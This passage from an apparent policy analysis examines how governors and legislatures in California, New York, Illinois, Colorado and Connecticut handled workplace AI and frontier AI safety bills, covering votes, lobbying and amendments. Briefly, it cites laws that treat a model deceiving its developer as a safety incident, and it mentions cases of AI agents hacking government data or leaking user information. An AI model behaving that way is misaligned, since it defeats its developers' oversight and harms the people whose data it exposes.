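- Its restrictions were too broad. He singled out a rule against using customer ratings as the main input, because ratings can help employers reward good workers.
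- The California Privacy Protection Agency was about to issue regulations that partly covered the same decisions, and he wanted to see how well they worked first.

The last objection resembles Newsom's stated reason for vetoing AB 316, the driverless-truck bill, which was that the DMV was already preparing rules. The objection also fits what he had said in 2024 about protecting innovation. SB 7 is good evidence for the view that the governor decides, because a Democratic legislature passed it and Newsom's earlier statements pointed to a veto.

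### What changed in the second bill

McNerney introduced a new version, SB 947, on February 2, 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the text that Newsom signed on September 30. The table compares that text with the vetoed bill.

| Clause | SB 7 (vetoed) | SB 947 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Notice before use | Written notice 30 days before a system is first used; job applicants also told | None |
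| Record of systems | Employer keeps an updated list | None |
| Customer ratings | May not be the only or primary input for employment decisions | No limit |
| Discipline and firing | Employer may not rely solely on a system | Same |
| Human review, if the employer relies mainly on a system | A person reviews the output and compiles other relevant information, "if any" | A person corroborates the decision, using the system's own data or other information |
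| If the review fails | No rule | Employer may not use the output |
| Workers' access to data | Copy of the last 12 months of data, once a year | "Meaningful, objective description" of the data |
| Notice after a decision | Required if the employer relied mainly on a system | Same, and must state that a person corroborated the output |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | Once it is shown that a system was used, the employer must prove it complied or did not mainly rely on it |
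| Civil penalty | $500 | $500 per violation |
| Exemption for federal work | Any federal contract or regulatory requirement for supplying the government | Only aircraft development and national security, military, space or defense products |
| Start date | Notices about existing systems due by April 1, 2026 | July 1, 2027 |

SB 947 is narrower than SB 7 but stricter in what it still covers. Legislators removed most of the duties that applied before anything had gone wrong. For decisions to discipline or fire a worker, they strengthened human review, increased the possible penalties and shifted part of the burden of proof to the employer.

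The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes a company whose AI cameras wrongly penalized delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. If such a company decides to fire a driver mainly because of the cameras' score, SB 947 requires someone to check the decision first, perhaps by watching the video. If the video shows that another car caused the incident, the score is misleading and the company is not allowed to use it. If the company fires the driver anyway, it could owe $500 for each violation.

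SB 7 would have required the company to tell the driver about the cameras in advance. Unlike SB 947, it would also have protected drivers who work as independent contractors, as many app-based drivers do.

The new human review also has a weakness, because the reviewer may use the same data that produced the score. A hurried manager could confirm the score just by looking at the numbers again. The June version of the bill had required an "independent investigation." An employer can also avoid the review if the score was only one of several considerations, although it now has to prove this.

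### How the second bill narrowed

SB 947 did not start out as a response to Newsom's veto message. Its early version left out the requirement for notice before use but was otherwise broader than SB 7. It restored the ban on predicting workers' behavior and the right to sue, both of which the Assembly had removed from SB 7, and kept the rule on customer ratings that Newsom had specifically criticized.

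It even added a rule on pay. Employers could not have used data about individual workers to help set pay unless they could show either that any differences in pay for similar work reflected the cost of doing it or that the data related directly to the worker's tasks.

McNerney then narrowed the bill in stages. In April he agreed to require human review only when an employer "primarily relies" on a system, not whenever a system assists. In early June the bill still included the pay rule, the ratings rule and the right to sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026). Two weeks later it no longer included any of them. By the final vote, legislators had also removed independent contractors from the bill, along with the ban on predictive analysis. The last amendments came on August 21, ten days before final passage, according to LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026).

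In its June analysis, the committee on privacy and consumer protection wrote that dropping the ratings rule was "directly responding to a concern raised in the governor's veto message." The committee reproduced Newsom's objections to notice and to broad restrictions but left out his request to wait for the privacy agency's regulations. SB 947 leaves those regulations in force, and its later start date gives the state some time to see how they work.

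### Who voted for the bills and who opposed them

Both bills split the legislature by party. SB 7 passed the Senate 28–9 and the Assembly 45–17. Matching the published names to parties shows that Democrats cast every yes vote and Republicans cast every no vote except one, which came from Assembly Democrat Anamarie Ávila Farías. The gap between the parties' yes rates was 100 points in the Senate and 98 in the Assembly.

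Those figures count only members who voted, so they don't reflect some Democrats' doubts. Fourteen Assembly Democrats cast no vote on SB 7, which had the same effect as voting no, and the bill passed with only four votes to spare. The legislature let the veto stand in March 2026.

SB 947 passed the Assembly 53–14 on August 30, 2026. The California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) called it a party-line vote, which would mean that eight more Democrats supported SB 947 than had supported SB 7. The Senate approved the final version 28–10 the next day, although LegiScan's separate list of roll calls gives 29 votes in favor. The Assembly vote was one short of the 54 needed for an override, so a veto by Newsom would probably have stood.

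The supporters and opponents barely changed. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses lists 55 supporters of SB 7, including the Teamsters, unions of nurses, teachers and firefighters, and the state Democratic Party. It lists 70 opponents, about half of them chambers of commerce. Uber and the technology trade group TechNet also opposed the bill.

Local governments opposed both bills because the rules would apply to them as employers. The League of California Cities, which had backed the unions on driverless trucks, opposed SB 947. Local agencies worried about the cost of reviewing decisions made with ordinary software for scheduling, billing and patient safety.

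Businesses objected to many of the clauses that McNerney later removed. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies said that a ban on predicting behavior would stop banks from using tools that detect fraud by employees. They also objected to giving workers raw data from proprietary systems. A manufacturers' group objected more broadly that requiring human review would slow routine decisions about attendance and productivity at companies with thousands of workers. That requirement remained in the final law.

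The Chamber still opposed SB 947 when Newsom signed it, objecting to compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). It had withdrawn its opposition to AB 1979, a bill on AI in health care, after legislators softened the oversight and liability rules, according to CalChamber's *Chamber Efforts Yield Success on Cost Drivers* (2026). McNerney's amendments to SB 947 therefore did not settle the dispute with business, but they may have been enough to satisfy the governor.

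Together with the votes on the driverless-truck bills, these votes support the view that the governor decides. Newsom vetoed a truck bill that passed the Assembly 70–1, but he signed SB 947, which probably had no Republican votes. Neither the size of the majority nor bipartisan support would have predicted those two decisions.

### Why Newsom signed

In his public statement, Newsom did not explain why he now accepted rules on automated firing. "AI should expand opportunity – not come at the expense of workers and families," he said in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). That reason for protecting workers would have applied equally to SB 7.

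A more specific explanation is that the redrafted bill, SB 947, contained neither of the two kinds of clause that Newsom had criticized by name. He also accepted a higher potential penalty and a burden of proof that favored workers, so his complaint that SB 7 was too broad was probably sincere and not a cover for opposing any regulation of employers.

But heavy cuts by the Assembly in 2025 had not saved SB 7. Those cuts removed clauses that business groups disliked and left in place the ones that Newsom would object to. The amendments to SB 947 may also have been meant for Assembly Democrats who had not voted on SB 7. McNerney needed their votes, and eight more yes votes suggest that he won some of them. The same changes could have reassured both those legislators and the governor, and the published record does not show which of them McNerney had in mind for each clause.

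Unions had also increased their pressure on Newsom. On February 4, 2026, labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early presidential primaries joined California's unions in calling for limits on AI at work. They said Newsom would have to be tougher on the technology industry if he wanted their support in 2028, according to Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026). Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, doubted that members would "walk precincts" for a candidate who ignored the threat to their jobs, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. At the time, people expected Newsom to resist.

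The unions had three main demands, and Newsom signed a bill on each. In every case, though, the law did less than they had asked for:

- They wanted limits on managers' use of predictive AI. SB 947 regulates discipline and firing but no longer bans predictions of workers' behavior.
- They wanted advance notice of job cuts caused by AI. An earlier version of SB 951 required at least 90 days' notice of any job losses caused by technology. The signed version adds information about AI to notices that the law already required for large layoffs, relocations and closures.
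- They wanted curbs on surveillance. AB 1883 restricts tools that infer emotions or collect data from the nervous system. AB 1331 once covered workers' off-duty areas, including their homes and vehicles, but the final law covers workplace bathrooms.

The unions would have had little reason to give up so much if pressure alone had been enough. They probably expected Newsom, or moderate Democrats in the Assembly, to reject stronger bills. CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) gave a similar account of the result on signing day.

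Unions credited their own campaign. In a release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, said the bills became law despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign." The release does not break down the lobbying spending. It shows that the unions regarded the laws as a real victory, even after the amendments.

Newsom's national ambitions are hard to separate from union pressure, because the unions' threat concerned his expected presidential campaign. He also openly aimed his signing-day announcement at Trump. Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House the day before and said they had made a "morally binding" agreement on safety, according to *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (Maxwell, 2026). Newsom replied that "super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House."

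September 30 was Newsom's last day to act on the year's bills, so the timing was less deliberate than it looks. A contrast with Trump may do more to explain how he presented the laws than why he signed them. Presidential ambition alone could have explained either decision, because a candidate needs wealthy donors from the technology industry as well as union volunteers.

Public worry about jobs had also become more prominent since 2025. In May 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to prepare workers and small businesses for disruption from AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). In June the state was promoting a public dashboard on AI and unemployment (Governor of California release, 2026). The labor federation said polls showed strong support for its bills among workers of all political views, but gave no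 figures.

This worry about jobs probably made signing more attractive, but it fits SB 951, on layoffs, better than SB 947. A rule about how employers discipline their remaining staff doesn't help a worker who has been replaced by software. The worry also doesn't explain why the ratings rule, the pay rule and protection for contractors disappeared.

The most likely account combines these explanations. Newsom's approaching campaign and public concern gave him reasons to sign something for workers in 2026, and legislators limited what they sent him because of his earlier objections. Based on his general belief in protecting innovation, one would have expected another veto. The view that the governor decides therefore explains California better if it includes his specific objections as well as his ideology.

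Annette Bernhardt, a researcher at the UC Berkeley Labor Center, called California's new AI labor laws "a breakthrough moment in tech policy" but said workers needed many more rights (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*).

### Polis's veto on wages and prices

Colorado's HB26-1210 contained a pay rule similar to the one California's legislators dropped. The bill would have limited the use of AI and data to set consumer prices and employees' wages. Polis vetoed it in June 2026.

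Supporters of such rules worry about practices like those in gig nursing. California's Senate privacy committee described apps that offer nurses different pay for the same shift in the same hospital. The apps may base an offer on what a nurse accepted before, how often she bids for shifts or how much debt she has. A nurse who badly needs money could receive a lower offer because the software predicts she will take it.

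Polis objected that the Colorado bill was too broad and would "capture innocuous uses of technology" that harmed neither consumers nor workers, Axios reported. Newsom had also called tools covered by SB 7 "innocuous." For example, an employer might use data to give its best salesperson a bonus, or a shop might offer regular customers a discount. Legislators who want to stop exploitative uses need a definition that excludes such practices, and both governors thought the bills before them lacked one.

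Polis's resistance to new business rules was well established by then, and it extended beyond AI. He had vetoed the first driverless-truck bill a year earlier, and in 2026 he also vetoed a bill that would have made it easier to form unions. He vetoed 12 bills that year, the most in any of his eight years in office, but he signed 436, so he rejected fewer than 3 percent of the bills he acted on. His broader record is better evidence for the view that the governor decides than the pricing veto would be alone.

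Polis and Newsom were both Democrats finishing their last legislative sessions as governor, and they made opposite choices on workplace AI, so departing governors do not consistently become friendlier to labor or to industry. But their bills differed. Polis rejected one that limited wage setting, while California's legislators had removed such limits from theirs before it reached Newsom.

### How Lamont stopped bills without vetoing them

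In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont stopped two broad AI bills, both numbered SB 2, before they reached his desk. Senator James Maroney, a Democrat, led the work on both.

Connecticut's 2024 bill would have required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including in employment. The Senate passed it 24–12, with Democrats in favor and Republicans against. Governor Lamont, a Democrat who had founded a cable television company, thought it was too early for such rules and did not want the state to go first on its own. House leaders did not call a vote after he indicated he would veto the bill.

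Maroney brought back a less demanding version in 2025, and the Senate passed it 32–4. Democrats held 25 of the 36 seats, so at least seven Republicans voted yes. Lamont still objected that the rules could discourage innovation, and the House again did not vote on it.

Connecticut's bill is stronger evidence than Virginia's veto that the governor decides. It won far more Republican support in its second year but failed again because Governor Lamont still opposed it. His party controlled both chambers, so a partisan dispute with the legislature cannot explain his opposition.

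The Senate's votes would also have met Connecticut's two-thirds threshold for an override, which is 24 senators. But Lamont had only threatened a veto, and legislators could not attempt an override until the House had passed the bill and he had vetoed it. House leaders may have had their own doubts about the bill, or may not have wanted to spend the last days of a session on a bill that their own governor opposed.

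In 2026 Lamont accepted narrower measures, including rules on AI-driven pricing, while Polis vetoed Colorado's limits on pricing and wages. Both were Democrats with business backgrounds and a record of resisting broad AI rules, so a label such as "pro-business" would not have predicted their different decisions on pricing.

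## Frontier AI safety bills in California, New York and Illinois

Three Democratic governors with Democratic legislatures have acted on bills meant to prevent catastrophes involving frontier models. In California, Newsom vetoed one in 2024 and signed a less demanding one in 2025. In New York, Hochul signed a bill on condition that legislators replace most of its text. In Illinois, Pritzker signed one that went further than the other two laws. Because the subject and the party in control were the same each time, neither alone can explain the different results.

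### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, at a cost of more than $100 million, which very few companies could afford. That many operations would take nearly four months on 10,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could be fully shut down, and write a safety plan. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm," such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

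Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general, and could not have punished employees who reported dangers. Companies that rent out large clusters would have had to identify any customer buying enough computing power to train a covered model.

The heaviest penalties applied to violations that caused death, injury, serious damage or an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum penalties were $10 million and then $30 million.

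The ban on releasing dangerous models worried companies most, because a court could later reject their judgment that a risk was reasonable. A company can comply with a duty to publish a plan just by publishing it.

### Who supported and opposed SB 1047

SB 1047 divided people who are usually on the same side. Among researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill. Yann LeCun, who had shared computing's Turing Award with them and worked for Meta at the time, opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li of Stanford.

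AI companies were also divided over the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments and, after getting many of them, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would have covered his company, xAI.

The bill's most prominent Democratic opponents were in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and several other members from California. San Francisco's mayor, London Breed, also opposed it. A Democratic governor who vetoed the bill would therefore have support within his own party.

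Critics were especially concerned about open models, which anyone can download. Developers of these models cannot shut down other people's copies or stop people from removing safeguards. Supporters replied that the bill's shutdown rule did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and that the cost threshold exempted nearly all start-ups.

In August, Wiener dropped plans for a state regulator and for criminal penalties for false statements. He also limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm occurred.

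The votes became more partisan even as the bill was weakened. The Senate passed an early version 32–1 in May, so at most one of its eight Republicans voted against it. In August the Assembly passed the amended bill by roughly three to one, and the Senate approved the changes by about 30 votes to nine. Republicans held nine Senate seats by then because one senator had switched parties, so the final total was close to what a party-line vote would have produced. The bill had become a national controversy over the summer, which probably explains more of the change than its text does.

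### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, two days after he vetoed the second driverless-truck bill. In his veto message, he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill regulated models by size and cost. Smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill might give the public a "false sense of security." He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting and was based on too little evidence about what AI systems can do.

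Newsom's objection about size cannot have been decisive. The law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and it focuses even more on the biggest companies because it reserves its main duties for developers with large revenues. Unlike the vetoed bill, it does not ban the release of a dangerous model. Given his stated wish to protect innovation, liability and the risk to the industry probably mattered more to him than his message implied.

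### The expert report and SB 53

When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to help the state develop rules for frontier models. Fei-Fei Li led the group with Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The group's final report, in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. It also favored outside checks. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) quotes the report's statement that "transparency and independent risk assessment are essential" if commercial incentives are to serve the public.

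Wiener had already introduced SB 53, a short bill on whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025 he expanded it to follow much of the report.

He kept SB 1047's computing threshold, safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. He dropped the ban on unsafe releases, the shutdown rule and the duties of computing companies. One version would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. The deadline for most incident reports lengthened from 72 hours to 15 days, and the maximum penalty became $1 million per violation.

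SB 53 also added a requirement that developers publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also give the state a summary of any catastrophic risks they find in their internal use of a model. This matters because a company can use a powerful model for months before the public hears of it.

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 59–7 and the Senate by 29–8. Republicans held 20 Assembly seats, so at least 13 of them voted yes or did not vote. The Senate vote was again close to party lines, as Republicans held ten seats there. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the final votes, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the earlier veto.

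The report gave Newsom a reason to sign a bill on a subject where he had recently vetoed one, and it gave Wiener a text that the governor's own advisers had endorsed. But the report does not explain everything in SB 53, which leaves out the independent checks that the experts wanted. City & State attributes significant changes in the bill to pressure from AI developers.

### New York's RAISE Act before and after Hochul

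Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, both Democrats, wrote the RAISE Act. In a memo that MultiState summarizes, Bores wrote that AI companies should have a safety plan, have a third party review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower clause before the final votes. Bores explained that labor law already covered most of what the whistleblower clause would have protected.

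The bill New York legislators passed in June 2025 was still closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. It also covered some "distilled" models, which are smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same amounts as under SB 1047 for a model that cost $100 million to train.

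The New York Senate passed S06953 by 58–1 and the Assembly passed it by 119–22. Democrats held 41 Senate seats and 103 Assembly seats, so at least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members voted yes. Among senators who voted, the share voting yes differed between the parties by at most six percentage points. BillTrack50's *NY S06953* lists 17 Senate sponsors, including two Republicans, George Borrello and Tony Palumbo. New York Republicans therefore gave this bill much more support than California Republicans gave SB 53, even though the New York bill was stricter.

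Opponents focused on Governor Hochul. One told WRVO (2025) that the state should encourage responsible AI development and that the bill "would push us the other way." Hochul already strongly supported Empire AI, a public-private research consortium in Buffalo. The sponsors later described "ferocious opposition from tech lobbyists and venture capitalists" in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

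Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators accepted SB 53's text in its place, according to MultiState. She wrote in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The sponsors accepted California's structure but won several changes to it:

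- Developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and must do so once they reasonably believe one has occurred.
- Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a company *handles* each risk. California asks how it *approaches* them.
- A new office in the Department of Financial Services oversees the law, pays for itself with fees on large developers and can add reporting requirements by regulation.
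- Repeat violations can cost $3 million.

The New York State Senate's amending bill, *S. 8828*, removed the ban on unsafe releases and the coverage of distilled models, and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. It also replaced the test based on training cost with one based on revenue. City & State notes that many AI developers have billions in investment but little revenue, and that the original test would have reached more Chinese companies. MultiState thinks that both versions cover the most advanced developers. Both points have some merit. A developer below $500 million in revenue must still publish a short report on each frontier model and disclose incidents, but it does not need a safety plan, which is the law's main duty. A start-up with large investment but little revenue could therefore build a frontier model without one.

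### Illinois adds yearly audits

Illinois legislators passed their law in a little over two weeks. They revived SB 315, a bill idle since April 2025, and filed the first of four Senate amendments on May 11, 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110–0 on May 27, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that all five no votes in the Illinois Senate came from Republicans. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats, so between 12 and 14 Republicans voted yes. The gap between the parties' support was between 26 and 29 percentage points in the Senate and zero in the House. Eleven Republicans sponsored the bill, including the party's leaders in both chambers.

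The Republican leader in the Senate, John Curran, was skeptical at first. On May 13 he complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbor from working as an auditor, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. Legislators then specified who could do an audit and what it had to include, and two weeks later Curran became a chief co-sponsor.

From 2028, every large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor each year. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier safety. It cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee cannot depend on the result. It can read unredacted documents, but the developer may ban note-taking or require the auditor to work on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

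These audits check whether a company has followed the law, including its own safety plan, but not whether its models are safe. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could promise to take four steps, take all four and still release something dangerous.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315. The trade group TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, another critic complained that the audits broke an understanding that the first three states would follow the same framework.

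Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026. Companies must file ownership and contact details with the state and protect whistleblowers from January 1, 2027, and the safety plans and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The act sets no later date for incident reports, so those should also start in 2027.

### The damage threshold is $1 billion

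The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The damage threshold is the same in California and New York. WTTW News wrongly reported the Illinois threshold as $1 million, perhaps because that is the maximum penalty for a first violation.

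The difference matters because many ordinary cyberattacks cost more than $1 million, but very few cost $1 billion. The high threshold also limits what companies must report. A "critical safety incident" has to involve death or injury, harm on the catastrophic scale, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent series of cases in which AI agents hacked into government data or leaked users' information. Most breaches of that kind would probably not qualify as critical safety incidents.

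### The four bills compared

The RAISE Act has two columns in the table because the version that takes effect in January 2027 differs so much from the one legislators passed in 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE as passed | RAISE as amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, and of some distilled models | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
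| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in detail | Yes, from 2028 |
| Ban on unsafe releases | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Outside audits | Yearly | None | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
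| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Final votes | Senate about 30–9; Assembly about three to one | Senate 29–8; Assembly 59–7 | Senate 58–1; Assembly 119–22 | Enacted as a chapter amendment | Senate 52–5; House 110–0 |
| Votes by party | Senate close to a party-line total | Senate close to a party-line total | At least 17 Republican senators and 16 Republican Assembly members in favor | | At least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican House members in favor |
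| Governor's action | Vetoed September 29, 2024 | Signed September 29, 2025 | Signed December 19, 2025, on condition of changes | Signed March 27, 2026 | Signed July 6, 2026 |

New York's amended act does not require audits, although WTTW News reported that it requires a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to qualify. MultiState confirms that New York and California both dropped audit requirements.

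The penalties in the signed laws are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer at the $500 million threshold, and an even smaller share for the largest developers, whose revenue is many times higher.

### Outside verifiers and whistleblowers

Illinois requires audits but has no system for licensing auditors. California took the opposite approach in September 2026 with SB 813, another McNerney bill. It lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert bodies that assess AI systems as "independent verification organizations" if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. The law does not require any company to use one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

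Organizations that California has vetted could eventually carry out the audits that Illinois requires. For now, a large developer in Illinois chooses and pays its own auditor. Kalkar and colleagues warn that such arrangements create conflicts of interest, and that developers have limited evaluators' access and given them very little time. Illinois's rules on fees and access partly address these concerns, but an auditor that wants to be rehired the next year still has a reason to be lenient.

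Other states have taken smaller steps. In May 2026, Connecticut created a pilot program that lets the state select up to five verification organizations. It also adopted a provision protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers. Neither measure requires companies to write safety plans. The whistleblower provision could still be useful in a state with few frontier developers, because employees often know about a problem long before a regulator does. Virginia asked a state commission to study whether verification organizations would work there.

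In New York, Gounardes has tried to restore what was removed from the RAISE Act. His bill to require third-party checks of developers' compliance went to a Senate committee in May 2026, while Illinois was debating its own audit requirement, according to Smith Moses (2026).

### Bills that failed in other states

Utah Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, in 2026. It would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, and protected whistleblowers. Republicans control both chambers and the governorship in Utah, and the bill's first House committee supported it unanimously.

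In February, the White House sent the state Senate's leadership a memo saying it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered the bill impossible to fix, Axios reported. The session ended in March without the bill becoming law. Legislative leaders may have had other reasons to let it die, but the memo's timing and bluntness make the White House's opposition the most likely cause. The bill failed even though it included child-protection rules and Trump's December 2025 order had an exemption for child safety.

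In Michigan, Republican Representative Sarah Lightner also proposed safety plans and yearly outside audits in 2025, but her bill had not become law by the time Illinois acted. Michigan's parties share control of the state government, so any bill there needs support from both. In Ohio, which Republicans control, legislators introduced a bill in December 2025 to create a voluntary license for verification organizations. Kalkar and colleagues still list it as a proposal. The bill would place no duty on developers, so opposition to heavy regulation is a poor explanation for its slow progress. Most bills fail for lack of time or attention, and this one may too.

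### Why the signed bills succeeded

Only states with Democratic trifectas have enacted frontier AI laws, but most Republicans who voted in Illinois, and nearly all of those who voted in New York's Senate, supported their state's bill. Illinois may differ from Utah because its Republicans were in the minority. Democrats could have passed SB 315 without them, so Republicans who voted yes did not have to answer to the White House for the result, whereas Utah Republicans would have been entirely responsible for passing a bill.

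The subject of these bills explains little about whether they become law, since Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which addressed the same subject. If subject determined the outcome, these bills would be expected to struggle, because a catastrophe that has not happened has no victims to testify. Sponsors have tried to make the danger more concrete. Representative Daniel Didech, the House sponsor in Illinois, said that an "AI-inspired mass shooting" and an attack on a water utility using AI had already taken place. He also mentioned Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company had said was too dangerous to release to the public.

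The results match the leading developers' positions more closely. SB 1047 failed after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, while SB 315, backed by OpenAI and Anthropic, passed the House unanimously despite TechNet's objections. One reason for the developers' support is that the laws came to demand less. The findings in New York's amending bill state that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published safety frameworks. A law requiring such frameworks adds little burden for those companies and makes their competitors publish them too.

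OpenAI also wanted consistency. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee in April that the company preferred federal rules but thought Illinois, California and New York could "help create a de facto national direction of travel." Legislators estimate that the three states have about 40 percent of the US AI market but only a fifth of the population.

In most of these cases, companies and governors favored the same outcome, which makes it hard to measure the influence of either. Newsom and Hochul each removed or rejected a ban on unsafe releases that the largest developers disliked. New York provides the clearest evidence of a governor's own influence, because Hochul replaced most of a stricter text that legislators of both parties had passed by large margins. Illinois suggests that governors do not always prefer the weakest version. Pritzker accepted audits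 that neither Newsom nor Hochul had required, though by then two leading developers had also accepted them.

### Whether voters divide as legislators do

Voters appear to be less divided on AI safety than California's legislators. Kalkar and colleagues cite 2026 Quinnipiac University polling in which 86 percent of Americans favored making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. About nine in ten supported guardrails for AI.

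Those totals are so high that most Republicans probably agree. If Republicans made up 30 percent of the people polled, and the 14 percent who did not favor the standards were all Republicans, then 16 of those 30 points, or 53 percent of Republicans, would still have favored them. The real figure is almost certainly higher, because some of the 14 percent must have been Democrats or independents.

Older polls that report results by party support this conclusion. In 2025 Gallup found that 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security, even if progress slowed. Another 2025 poll, cited in the newsletter *AISN 57 The RAISE Act*, found that Republican voters opposed a federal moratorium on state AI laws by 50 to 30 percent.

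Support for particular remedies is less firm. In a 2025 survey by Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification organizations, 67 percent of respondents had a positive impression of the idea. Few of them can have known much about such organizations beforehand, so their answers depended heavily on how the survey described them.

Polls like these also don't measure how much voters care. A Republican voter in Utah who cares more about taxes or schools can favor safety standards and still vote for a legislator who let HB 286 die. Legislators know this, so a large majority's support helps a bill's sponsor less than the Quinnipiac figures suggest.

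## Whether large majorities or narrower drafting prevent a veto

Hochul had most of the RAISE Act rewritten even though all but one of the state senators who voted had supported it. Sponsors who fear a veto can try to win more votes or narrow the bill, and the four explanations differ on whether either works. On the party view, a bill that both parties support should be safe. On the subject view, a narrow bill against an obvious harm should be safe. If organized interests decide, narrowing the bill helps when it satisfies the strongest opponents. If the governor decides, it helps only when it meets that governor's own objections.

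### The veto as a bargain

Political scientists often treat a veto as one step in a negotiation. The best-known account, Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), is about US presidents. It assumes that each side has a preferred policy and will accept anything it likes better than existing law.

Suppose a scale measures regulation from 0 (none) to 10 (very strict). Existing law is at 0, the legislature wants 8 and the governor wants 3. The governor prefers any bill between 0 and 6 to no bill, because every point in that range is closer to 3 than 0 is. Legislators who know this will pass a bill just under 6, and the governor will sign it.

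A large majority changes the result only if two-thirds of each chamber would vote to override the governor, in which case the legislature can ignore the governor's objection. If too many members would back down, a bill that passed unanimously is as vulnerable to a veto as one that passed by a single vote.

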